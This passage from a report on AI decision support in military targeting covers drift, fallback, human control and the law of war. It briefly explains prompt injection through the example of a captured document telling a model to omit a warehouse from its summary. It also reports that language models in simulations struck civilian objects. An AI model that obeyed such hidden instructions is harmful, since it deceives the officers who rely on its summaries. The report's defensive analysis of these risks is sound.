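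Probasco and colleagues also want any deployment to be reversible, which means keeping the old version ready to run. A model can also get worse without an update, when the season or the enemy's habits change. Courtney recommends automatic monitoring for such drift and notes that the monthly reports Hegseth ordered concentrate on new capabilities rather than systems already in use.

### When the system is down or deceived

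If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000, they cannot do all of it by hand when the network fails. The staff has to decide beforehand which work continues. It might keep tracking its own units and checking urgent targets, and postpone everything else. It also needs recent, time-stamped copies of the map and the no-strike list that it can use without the network. Somebody must have the authority to declare the switch to manual work, so that some of the staff don't keep using a map that has stopped updating.

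Rehearsal may be harder to arrange under the January strategy because exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI risk a review of their funding. An exercise in which the AI fails halfway through would meet the requirement to use AI and also test the fallback.

An enemy can deceive the system without anything on the screen looking wrong. It can park decoy lorries outside an empty building, as armies did long before computers. Besides data poisoning, Courtney lists newer methods from guidance by the US standards institute NIST, such as crafting inputs that a model misreads. In a "prompt injection", the enemy hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an instruction in a captured document to leave the warehouse out of its summary. Courtney's most urgent complaint is that the Pentagon tests performance and resistance to attack separately, so a system can pass its operational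 tests and still be easy to fool.

A headquarters can look for deception by having analysts check a random sample of target nominations against sources outside the system. If the enemy has corrupted 50 of a day's 500 nominations, a sample of 20 has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one nomination is corrupted, the chance is 4 per cent. Sampling can reveal that something is wrong with the system, but it can't replace the check on each target.

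### What CSET recommends, and what it would prevent

Probasco and colleagues first recommend that a commander decide when, where and for what a system may be used, and change those limits as conditions change. This is meant to keep people from using a tool for work that nobody has tested it for. For instance, a program that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsafe for a senior commander, who lacks the background to notice when a summary omits an indicator. The US Navy already sets such limits for its Close-in Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire automatically only under strict conditions.

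The limits should also reflect the data behind an answer. Software can predict where a missile will land because the physics is well understood. Popular uprisings are harder to predict because there are at most hundreds of past cases, and social media gives a distorted picture of what people will do. Some uncertainty remains however much data there is, as with a fair coin toss. Asking about data quality before deployment would keep a commander from trusting a guess about the enemy's next move as much as a calculated missile trajectory.

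Two more recommendations are that operators qualify on the system, with examinations for those involved in lethal decisions, and that the whole unit be certified repeatedly. Individual qualification guards against operators who don't know the system's weak points. Repeated certification would catch units whose trained people have moved on or whose work has changed. Language models add a risk because they can invent plausible reasons for a recommendation, and explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Probasco and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 and 2023 as evidence of this effect, so it may differ with current models.

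The fourth recommendation is to have a "responsible AI officer" in each unit, modeled on the safety officers many units already have. Without one, a sergeant who notices that the detector fails in fog may have nobody to tell, and a warning from another unit may not reach anyone who understands it. The fifth recommendation is to keep incident records, which the same officer would do. The records would go into a central, searchable collection so that one headquarters doesn't repeat another's mistake. Probasco and colleagues want some of the reports published, although they expect commanders to prefer secrecy.

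No trial shows how much these measures would reduce errors. The argument for them is that they resemble military safety programmes, but they also share a weakness of those programmes, which is that an officer whose reports slow the unit down still answers to its commander. Reporting incidents to a higher authority, as Probasco and colleagues propose, would help only if that authority has the staff to read the reports.

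### Orders for speed and an understaffed office

Hegseth's strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI behaviour that doesn't fully match what people want. Seven "pace-setting projects" report progress every month. One of them, Agent Network, covers AI for decision support from campaign planning to the strike. Every service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an AI integration lead, whose task is to develop the technology alongside the way forces fight.

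The CDAO has to measure how quickly the projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Future funding will depend largely on use and effect on missions. But heavy use may also mean that staff have stopped questioning a system, and Hegseth did not specifically order anyone to measure error rates.

The same office oversees Responsible AI, the department's programme for making its systems safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the programme's progress in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the CDAO had filled three of its ten Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in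 April. A council for sharing methods between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports that officials from four parts of the department described problems in those months that could have been eased by collaboration. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where targeting software runs. The Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models.

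GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI project each. Four replied that none of the project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system's output continuously, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Findings from ten projects cannot be generalised to the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported. Nine of the ten organisations had set up their own oversight bodies or begun to, so the central office does not do all the oversight. The shortage in the central office matters most for work that no single service can do, such as passing lessons from one service to another.

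The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing needs. But CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. On that view, the seven empty posts are also a problem for a commander who wants speed, because staff in those posts would have helped establish which systems can be trusted.

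### When the supplier sets terms

A headquarters that looks after its data and tests its models still depends on the company that makes the models. The company negotiates what the contract permits, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and may change how the model behaves in the next version. Commercial licences can also restrict a product to one programme or group of users. Courtney warns that lawyers may have to review older contracts one by one before the services can share a model.

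The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was about such terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy required new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept this condition, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and in March ordered its products removed within 180 days.

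The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on Claude to work when needed. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's power to alter the model and its safeguards, and an episode in which one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. A commander who has built a plan around a model cannot easily replace the model halfway through. Another argument is that the law and elected leaders should set the limits on military force, and a supplier should not add its own.

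Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. It had stated its restrictions openly in the contract. In a later petition, the company argued that the government could now exclude any contractor without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As written, neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions covered advice to an officer who approves each strike, so the practical disruption for headquarters using Maven came from the order to remove Claude.

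The courts have reached different results because the Pentagon used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. A federal judge in California blocked the designation under the first law in March and set it aside on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". Vincent reported in October that the judge found the Pentagon's actions retaliatory.

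The second designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and accepted that Anthropic meant well. The two judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its public views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion and so not to cover an open contractual restriction. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the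 Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three similar pro-government rulings since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

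Changing supplier does not solve the problem of unpredictability, because Claude's replacements are AI models too. During the oral argument in May, two of the judges described AI models as unpredictable and as a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An "any lawful use" clause establishes what the military may ask of a model, but the model can still refuse a lawful request or answer it badly. A headquarters can include its most sensitive lawful tasks in the tests it runs on each new version, and keep a second supplier's model ready. Hegseth's strategy makes switching models easier by requiring AI systems to have documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

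## What makes human control of a command decision meaningful?

Officers may approve strikes without thinking about them even when their headquarters has current data, a well-tested model and a second supplier. Governments usually respond to this worry by promising that a human will remain in control. A stronger standard, usually called "meaningful human control", requires that people have the knowledge, time and authority to shape a decision and can answer for it afterwards.

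### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and used it in April 2013 to challenge its own government. A junior defence minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as a small technical step that could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that somebody always sets some limits on a machine's mission, so a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing.

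The group proposed three requirements for each attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information, including why the system suggested a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

Article 36 (2016) later reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. The group was writing about autonomous weapons, but the second premise applies equally to an officer who clicks through a list of target nominations.

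The 2016 paper also warned that the meaning of "an attack" could broaden. If a hundred strikes count as one attack, a single human judgement covers all of them, and nobody considers the civilians near any particular building. Decision-support software makes this easy, because a commander can approve a whole list of targets as quickly as one.

### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 deliberately left states to define "meaningful". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the first full philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of when people are responsible for their ordinary actions, which holds that whatever leads a person to act must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first condition, because even a strong reason would not change what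 they do, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and adapt both conditions to it. They call the first one tracking. The people and software together must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To make this precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to the suspected ammunition depot, this gives two conditions:

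- If the building did not hold ammunition, the system would not report that it did.
- If the building did hold ammunition, the system would report that it did.

The outdated database entry for the flour warehouse fails the first condition, since it would read "ammunition storage" whatever was inside. It would fail even if the building still held shells, because the entry would then be right by luck. An accuracy score can hide this failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

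The system must also follow people's reasons as they change. If the commander decides that the town's food supply matters more than a quick strike, the ranking of targets should change too. The reasons can be those of designers, lawmakers or senior commanders rather than the officer at the screen, a point that later became important to people who want to place control earlier in the process. Control does not guarantee a good outcome, because a force in full control of its systems can still pursue an unjust aim.

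The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person need not be the last one to act. A drunk driver may be too impaired to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots have a duty to check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If they could not have discovered a fault, responsibility passes to the designers or inspectors.

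An officer who accepts a shift without asking how many targets to expect has neglected a duty. But if a superior set an impossible pace and the officer had no say in it, much of the responsibility lies with the superior.

The condition that "at least one person" understand the decision can be hard to meet because knowledge in a headquarters is often split. An engineer who understands the model may know nothing about the town, while the officer who knows the town may not know how the model fails. Unless someone combines their knowledge before the strike, there may be no one who understands what is being approved.

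### Five questions about one approval

Suppose a depot appears on an officer's screen at 02:40, with a recommendation to strike it at 03:00. To judge whether the officer has meaningful control over the decision, a headquarters can ask whether the officer knows where the recommendation came from, whether there is time to check it, whether there is other evidence, whether the officer has the authority to refuse, and whether refusing would carry a penalty.

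An officer can understand where a recommendation came from without knowing how a neural network works. The officer needs to see that the count of twelve lorries came from an object detector an hour ago, and that the words "ammunition storage" came from a database entry last checked in 2014. It also helps to know how each source tends to fail. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain that machine-learning systems make different mistakes from people, including some that look absurd to a human. Experience with tired analysts is therefore a poor guide to the software's mistakes.

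Other evidence counts as a check on the recommendation only if it does not come from the same database entry. If the officer has no such evidence, they should be able to request some and postpone the decision until it arrives.

An officer's authority to refuse a target gives less protection against error if the headquarters can send the refused target to another officer. Suppose that each of three officers would wrongly approve a bad target one time in five, and that their errors are independent. If the target moves to the next officer after each refusal, the chance that one of them approves it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If the same three officers must all approve it, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

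The question about penalties follows from the theory of responsibility, in which a coercive threat can excuse the person who gives in to it. Pressure to approve could come from formal punishment or from something as simple as a chart that ranks officers by targets processed per hour. Even without a chart, the incentives favor approval. If an officer refuses a real depot, everyone may learn of it when the shells reach the front, but a wrong approval may never be discovered.

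A headquarters can look for signs of such pressure in its own records. If one nomination in twenty is wrong, the chance that an officer receives 100 correct ones in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A hundred approvals without a refusal therefore suggest either that far fewer than one in twenty nominations are wrong, or that the officer isn't really checking them. The records alone don't show which, so somebody has to recheck a sample of the nominations.

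An officer who fails most of these tests may still take the blame. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, scientists at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, call this "nominal" control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no influence. The paper also uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

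### A thousand targets in a day

Working without a break, a single approver with a thousand targets to consider in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty approvers dividing the same targets among themselves would have about 29 minutes for each target.

If the twenty officers work 12-hour shifts, ten are on duty at any time and the average time per target falls to just over 14 minutes. Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of them come within six hours, the ten officers on duty have about seven minutes for each.

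Whether seven or 14 minutes is enough depends on what a check involves. An officer might need two minutes to read the file, three to find out how old the database entry is, five to compare satellite images, ten to search for an independent source and five to consult a legal adviser, for a total of 25 minutes. A thousand such checks would take about 417 hours, but twenty people each working one 12-hour shift can supply only 240.

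Checking targets before the operation reduces the work left for the day itself. Suppose the staff fully checked 800 of the thousand targets during the previous week, and each of these needs only a five-minute review on the day for anything that has changed. The reviews take 67 hours and full checks of the 200 new targets take 83, for a total of 150 hours. The same twenty people can do this and have 90 hours left for difficult cases. The earlier checks took 333 hours, or about two working days for the whole team, but the staff did them when nobody was waiting for an answer.

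By the same calculation, the team can handle at most 470 new targets among the thousand in the 240 hours available. A force is most likely to stay below that limit at the start of a campaign, when it is working through a prepared list. As the list runs out and the enemy moves, more targets are new, and the headquarters has to add approvers or slow down.

Earlier checks also go out of date because, as Article 36 pointed out in 2016, information about a target's surroundings becomes less accurate with time. If 2 per cent of buildings change use each year, about 146 of 800 entries will be wrong ten years after the last check, compared with one or two after a month. A five-minute review of a fresh satellite image would probably miss most of those 146, because a flour warehouse and an ammunition store can look the same from above. Relying on an early check to save time is therefore safe only if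 the check was genuine and recent.

Splitting the work between twenty people also creates inconsistency, because some will be more cautious than others. They might reach different decisions about two identical warehouses, depending on who was on shift. Only common rules set beforehand can prevent that.

Time pressure now worries legislators as well as researchers. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that time pressure and complexity may make oversight more formal than meaningful.

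### Should control come earlier?

Some researchers and officers think people exercise control mainly through decisions made before a target reaches the approval screen. They write the rules of engagement, choose which categories of target may be attacked, set the confidence a system needs before it nominates a target, and decide what tests the system must pass. The lawyer Mark Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, thinks that following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough to preserve meaningful control. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro disagree, and insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

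The upstream view fits the way armies already work. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the word "control" with "command", because control is hard to reconcile with delegation, even among people. A general who trusts a subordinate to carry out the commander's intent doesn't approve each of the subordinate's decisions, but few would say the general has lost command. *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests "advance control directives", in which commanders decide beforehand what a system may do. The United States avoids the word "control" for a similar reason and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports the American view that "control" could suggest that a machine needs constant human input.

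The best argument for upstream control is that people set the rules when they have time to think, and the rules then apply equally to every case on every shift. A rule that no building may be nominated unless somebody has confirmed its use within the past 90 days would have excluded the flour warehouse before any officer saw it. Lawyers, engineers and commanders can debate such a rule for weeks and test it on old cases. An officer with 86 seconds is a weak safeguard, however conscientious. According to Boardman and McNeish, Umbrello (2021) considers control over design the stricter kind, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does.

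A confidence threshold set before the software reaches a commander can determine how much risk of a wrongful strike is accepted. Suppose a commander thinks that one wrongful strike is as bad as missing nineteen real depots. If *p* is the probability that the building is a depot, a strike is worthwhile only if *p* > 19(1 − *p*), or *p* > 95 per cent. If the software arrives with a threshold of 80 per cent, that threshold implies that a wrongful strike is only four times as bad as a missed depot. Whoever chose it made a moral decision for every officer who uses the system, perhaps without knowing it, and a commander who has never asked about the threshold has left that decision to a software company. The law of war doesn't reduce to such a ratio, and a model's confidence score of 95 per cent is useful only if the model is right about 95 per cent of the time when it gives that score.

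Sometimes people can control a system only by setting limits beforehand. Boardman and McNeish list cases in which the enemy has cut communications, an incoming missile leaves only seconds to react, or there are more systems than people can watch. They add that whoever sets the limits must think through the moral, ethical and legal complications in advance.

The main objection is that nobody can foresee every case the rules must cover. Suppose shelling drives thirty families from their homes at midnight, and they shelter in the warehouse. The building really is an ammunition depot, its entry is a week old, and it passes every rule and threshold. The people who wrote the rules did not know about the families, but an officer who looks at the site at 02:40 might see them. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* names this as the risk of automating simple yes-or-no decisions, since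 events can fall outside the limits that people set.

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes the ability machines lack as "prudential judgment", the application of broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. The advocacy group Article 36 goes further and argues that programming this judgement in advance would abandon the case-by-case approach that the law of war rests on. That argument would hold even if the software became more accurate than any officer.

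Much of the disagreement depends on how much can change after people have set the rules. When a missile is approaching a ship on the open sea, an officer could learn little in the last few seconds that would justify holding fire. In an inhabited town, a great deal can change in an hour. Setting rules in advance can therefore provide most of the human control in the first case but not in the second. Good rules are still valuable in a town because they remove the predictable errors and leave the person approving a decision more time for the unpredictable ones.

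Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows for this division of labour, since the relevant reasons and the responsible person can be anywhere along the chain. But it also requires the system to respond to the facts of the case, and some of those facts don't exist until just before the strike. When control moves upstream, the five questions apply there too, so the person who set the threshold should know how the developers tested the model, have had time to study the results, have seen evidence other than the supplier's, and have been free to say no.

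### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Many critics accept the aim of "meaningful human control" but think the phrase is too imprecise to apply. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, calls it a problematic tool for law and policy because it is ambiguous and lacks a unifying theory, a concern that several states have also raised at the United Nations. Kwik proposes breaking the phrase into elements that a force can examine separately, such as users' awareness of how the weapon works and their control over where and when they use it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, set out to resolve an ambiguity in the philosophical version of the concept so that designers could apply it.

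In 2016, Article 36 answered the criticism that "meaningful" is vague by arguing that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone defined the control they required. Later experience in Britain supports this. When the government adopted the wording "context appropriate human involvement", UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, objected that it "could mean almost anything". A vague standard can still decide clear cases. If one person made all the decisions, the US Army's goal of 1,000 an hour would leave 3.6 seconds per target, and no plausible definition would count that as meaningful control of a strike on a building in a town. But the phrase "meaningful control" isn't precise enough on its own to determine whether 14 minutes would be enough.

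NATO researchers have tried to turn meaningful human control into something engineers can test. Their report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (dated December 2025, released 14 January 2026), classifies control by whether people exercise it in real time or beforehand, alone or as a group, and directly or indirectly. An officer who rejects a depot as a target exercises direct control in real time, while a commander who rules out a whole category of targets exercises prior control over many cases.

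The NATO report proposes 17 methods for securing control. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, they range from design guidelines to training for whole organisations and ways of measuring situational awareness, which is how well people understand what is happening around them. An organisation could measure situational awareness by pausing an exercise and asking officers what is at the site and how they know. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* reports the group's main conclusion that control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations and needs attention throughout a system's life.

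The report uses a "bowtie" model to show how the methods fit together. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) had also presented this model, which connects one person and one machine to their organisation, society and wider environment. It illustrates how a decision in a ministry can affect what happens at a screen, but it gives no figure for how much control is enough. The researchers say that no single solution fits every system, and they hope others will develop their methods into practical ones.

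The group's draft requirements for new systems, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce, come closer to a test. They rest on six dimensions of control:

- freedom to choose between courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- time to decide
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

Each dimension has a matching requirement with a placeholder in brackets, which each project has to replace with a figure. For example, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and act. A targeting project might specify 25 minutes for a new nomination and five for one that the staff checked within the past month. Testers could then send nominations at the planned rate to officers in a simulated headquarters and see whether they get that time.

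The vagueness remains in the blanks, because a rushed project team could fill one in with "86 seconds". None of the six dimensions covers pressure on an officer to approve. Boardman and McNeish address that separately, by calling for an organisational culture that supports accountability and for ways to report mistakes and loss of control.

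## What do law and policy require of a commander who uses AI?

The law of war sets limits that a project team cannot change. None of its rules on attack mentions AI, and they bind a commander whether a target nomination comes from a scout, a card index or Maven. Policy adds further requirements. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds the department's personnel as an order does, but the Secretary can change it. The international texts on military AI, from a 2023 declaration to the US-Chinese understanding of November 2026, are pledges that no court enforces.

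### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, gives the fullest statement of the duties in attack. It binds the states that have joined it, which include most of NATO but not the United States, Israel or Türkiye. Most lawyers regard the core of these duties as customary law, which binds every state. The United States accepts much of that core but disputes some details.

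Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The warehouse would qualify if it held shells, but not if it held flour for the town. If there is doubt about whether something normally civilian, such as a house or a school, is still civilian, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is, but sets no percentage for how much doubt triggers the presumption. A 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual brought the American position closer to this rule by directing commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

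The proportionality rule applies only if the target is a military objective. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate the harm, perhaps four deaths from the bomb and eleven more if stored shells explode, but it cannot determine how many deaths would be excessive for a week without enemy artillery fire, because the two have no common unit. A low casualty estimate also cannot make up for doubt about whether the target is a military objective. If the building holds only the town's flour, striking it is unlawful even when nobody is inside.

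AI advice makes the most difference to the duty of precaution. Planners and commanders must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce the harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Many states define "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. A check that takes 25 minutes may be feasible for a depot that has stood for years but not for a rocket launcher about to fire.

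### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by the information available at the time. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to devastate the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him through it, but they did not. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because the danger had looked real from the information he had.

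But an honest belief is not always enough. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. It judged proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". A commander may therefore escape blame for relying on a false report, but not for ignoring a photograph in the same file that contradicts it.

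Commanders can reasonably rely on a source whose inner workings nobody can inspect, as they already do with human informants. NATO intelligence staffs grade each source from A to F for reliability and each report from 1 to 6 for credibility. An untested model belongs at F, which means that there is no basis for judging the source, even if its confidence scores are high. If a model has been tested, the commander needs to know how it did on similar cases. Trabucco and Larsen accordingly recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. Much of the burden therefore falls on the people who buy and test the software. If they can't tell a commander how often it is wrong about warehouses, the reasonable response is to look for other evidence.

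Such test results can differ widely between products. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three language models act as states in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with Llama 3.1 averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaging 0.90. Their choices also allowed more civilian harm late in a crisis than early on. These models are now old, nobody had adapted them for military work, and they picked actions themselves instead of advising an officer, so the figures don't predict how a current command system would behave. But they do support Drinkall's view that choosing a model is also a choice about legal risk, which a commander can't make well without comparable tests of the available models.

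A model differs from an informant in the scale of the errors it can cause. A bad informant may mislead a staff about one building, but a model can repeat its error across a whole target list. Suppose a system is wrong about 5 per cent of the sites it nominates, and a headquarters approves 200 in a day without further checks. Each approval has a 95 per cent chance of being right, but the commander who authorised the procedure can expect about ten wrongful strikes. The chance of having none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than one in 10,000.

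The law applies to each attack separately, and there is no settled rule on what error rate is tolerable across a campaign. But the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target can help assess whether more checking was required. If another ten-minute check per site would catch half the errors, checking all 200 sites would take about 33 hours of staff time and prevent about five wrongful strikes. A headquarters with 20 approvers on 12-hour shifts would find it hard to argue that these checks were not feasible.

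The same standard can count against a commander who ignores the software, because the information available at the time includes its alert that a bus has pulled up outside the depot. After two false alarms, an officer may doubt the third alert, but if a glance at the live video would show whether the bus is there, the duty of precaution requires the officer to look.

### Who answers for a mistaken strike?

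A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be directly guilty of it. Command responsibility also covers crimes the commander did not order. Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes, they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, and the crimes resulted from their failure to exercise proper control. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the statute, but customary law contains a similar rule.

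If an analyst knows that the warehouse holds flour but nominates it as a target to meet a quota, and the commander did nothing after audits showed that this analyst had invented evidence, both could be liable. If instead the analyst is honest, the database is wrong and the officer approves the strike in good faith, the people have made a mistake, which is not normally a war crime, and software cannot commit a crime. Command responsibility requires an underlying crime, so it would not normally apply.

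Philosophers described a broader version of this problem before the present systems existed. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers and users may not have enough control over it to be fairly blamed. He called this a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, reasoning that the programmer could not foresee what the machine would do, the commander did not choose it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Drinkall notes that with decision support, the worry is that the combination of people and software obscures who was responsible.

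The usual reply is that the person who approved the strike and the people who decided how such approvals would work remain answerable. The officer knew, or should have asked, how reliable the nomination was. Someone else chose the confidence threshold, the number of targets per shift and the date by which analysts had to recheck each entry. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from an international group of experts on autonomous weapons, likewise holds that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Sparrow's argument is also weaker when AI only advises than when a weapon is autonomous, because a person chose the target.

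This reply shows who should be held responsible, but a court may not be able to convict them. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew mistook it for a building that the Taliban had seized. US investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. This happened without learning software, so AI widens an existing gap in the law.

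The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as intent. The judges in the Galić case held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly but not negligently. On that reading, an officer who knew that many nominations were wrong and approved them without reading them might be guilty of a crime. The Rome Statute's general rule on intent is stricter, and lawyers dispute whether recklessness is ever enough to meet it.

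Other forms of responsibility do not require criminal intent. For instance, American military law punishes neglect of duty, and a state that is party to Protocol I is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation. These forms of responsibility can cover decisions about the threshold and staffing as well as the final approval. They depend on the state's willingness to investigate itself and on records that show who set each rule. Without such records, only the officer who gave the final approval is likely to be blamed.

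### Does advice need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Protocol I requires parties to determine, before using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party, but Pentagon policy requires its own legal reviews of weapons. Trabucco and Larsen raise open legal questions for Denmark, including whether software that only advises needs such a review.

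The case for a review rests on the word "method". A force that lets software compile its target list has changed its method of fighting, even if it uses the same bombs, and a false nomination can destroy a flour warehouse just as a faulty guidance system can. Reviewers also have weeks to ask questions that an officer on shift can't, such as what data the developer used and whether the tests covered towns.

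Opponents of a broad duty answer that the software injures nobody until a person acts on its output. If influence on an attack were enough to require review, lawyers would also have to review maps, radios and weather forecasts. A reviewer might also find little to say, because a program that ranks buildings is lawful in some uses and unlawful in others, depending on how the headquarters checks its output. Those checks may change after the review.

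UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons may have blurred this line further. The December 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. The text that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 replaced this with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating it.

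In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover parts of a looser network. The old wording required functional integration, which excluded components that help a weapon but are not necessary to it, such as a weather station that supports a missile battery. If components need only operate together, an analytical program that sends a target to a weapon might count as part of a weapon system and therefore need review. The group's chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

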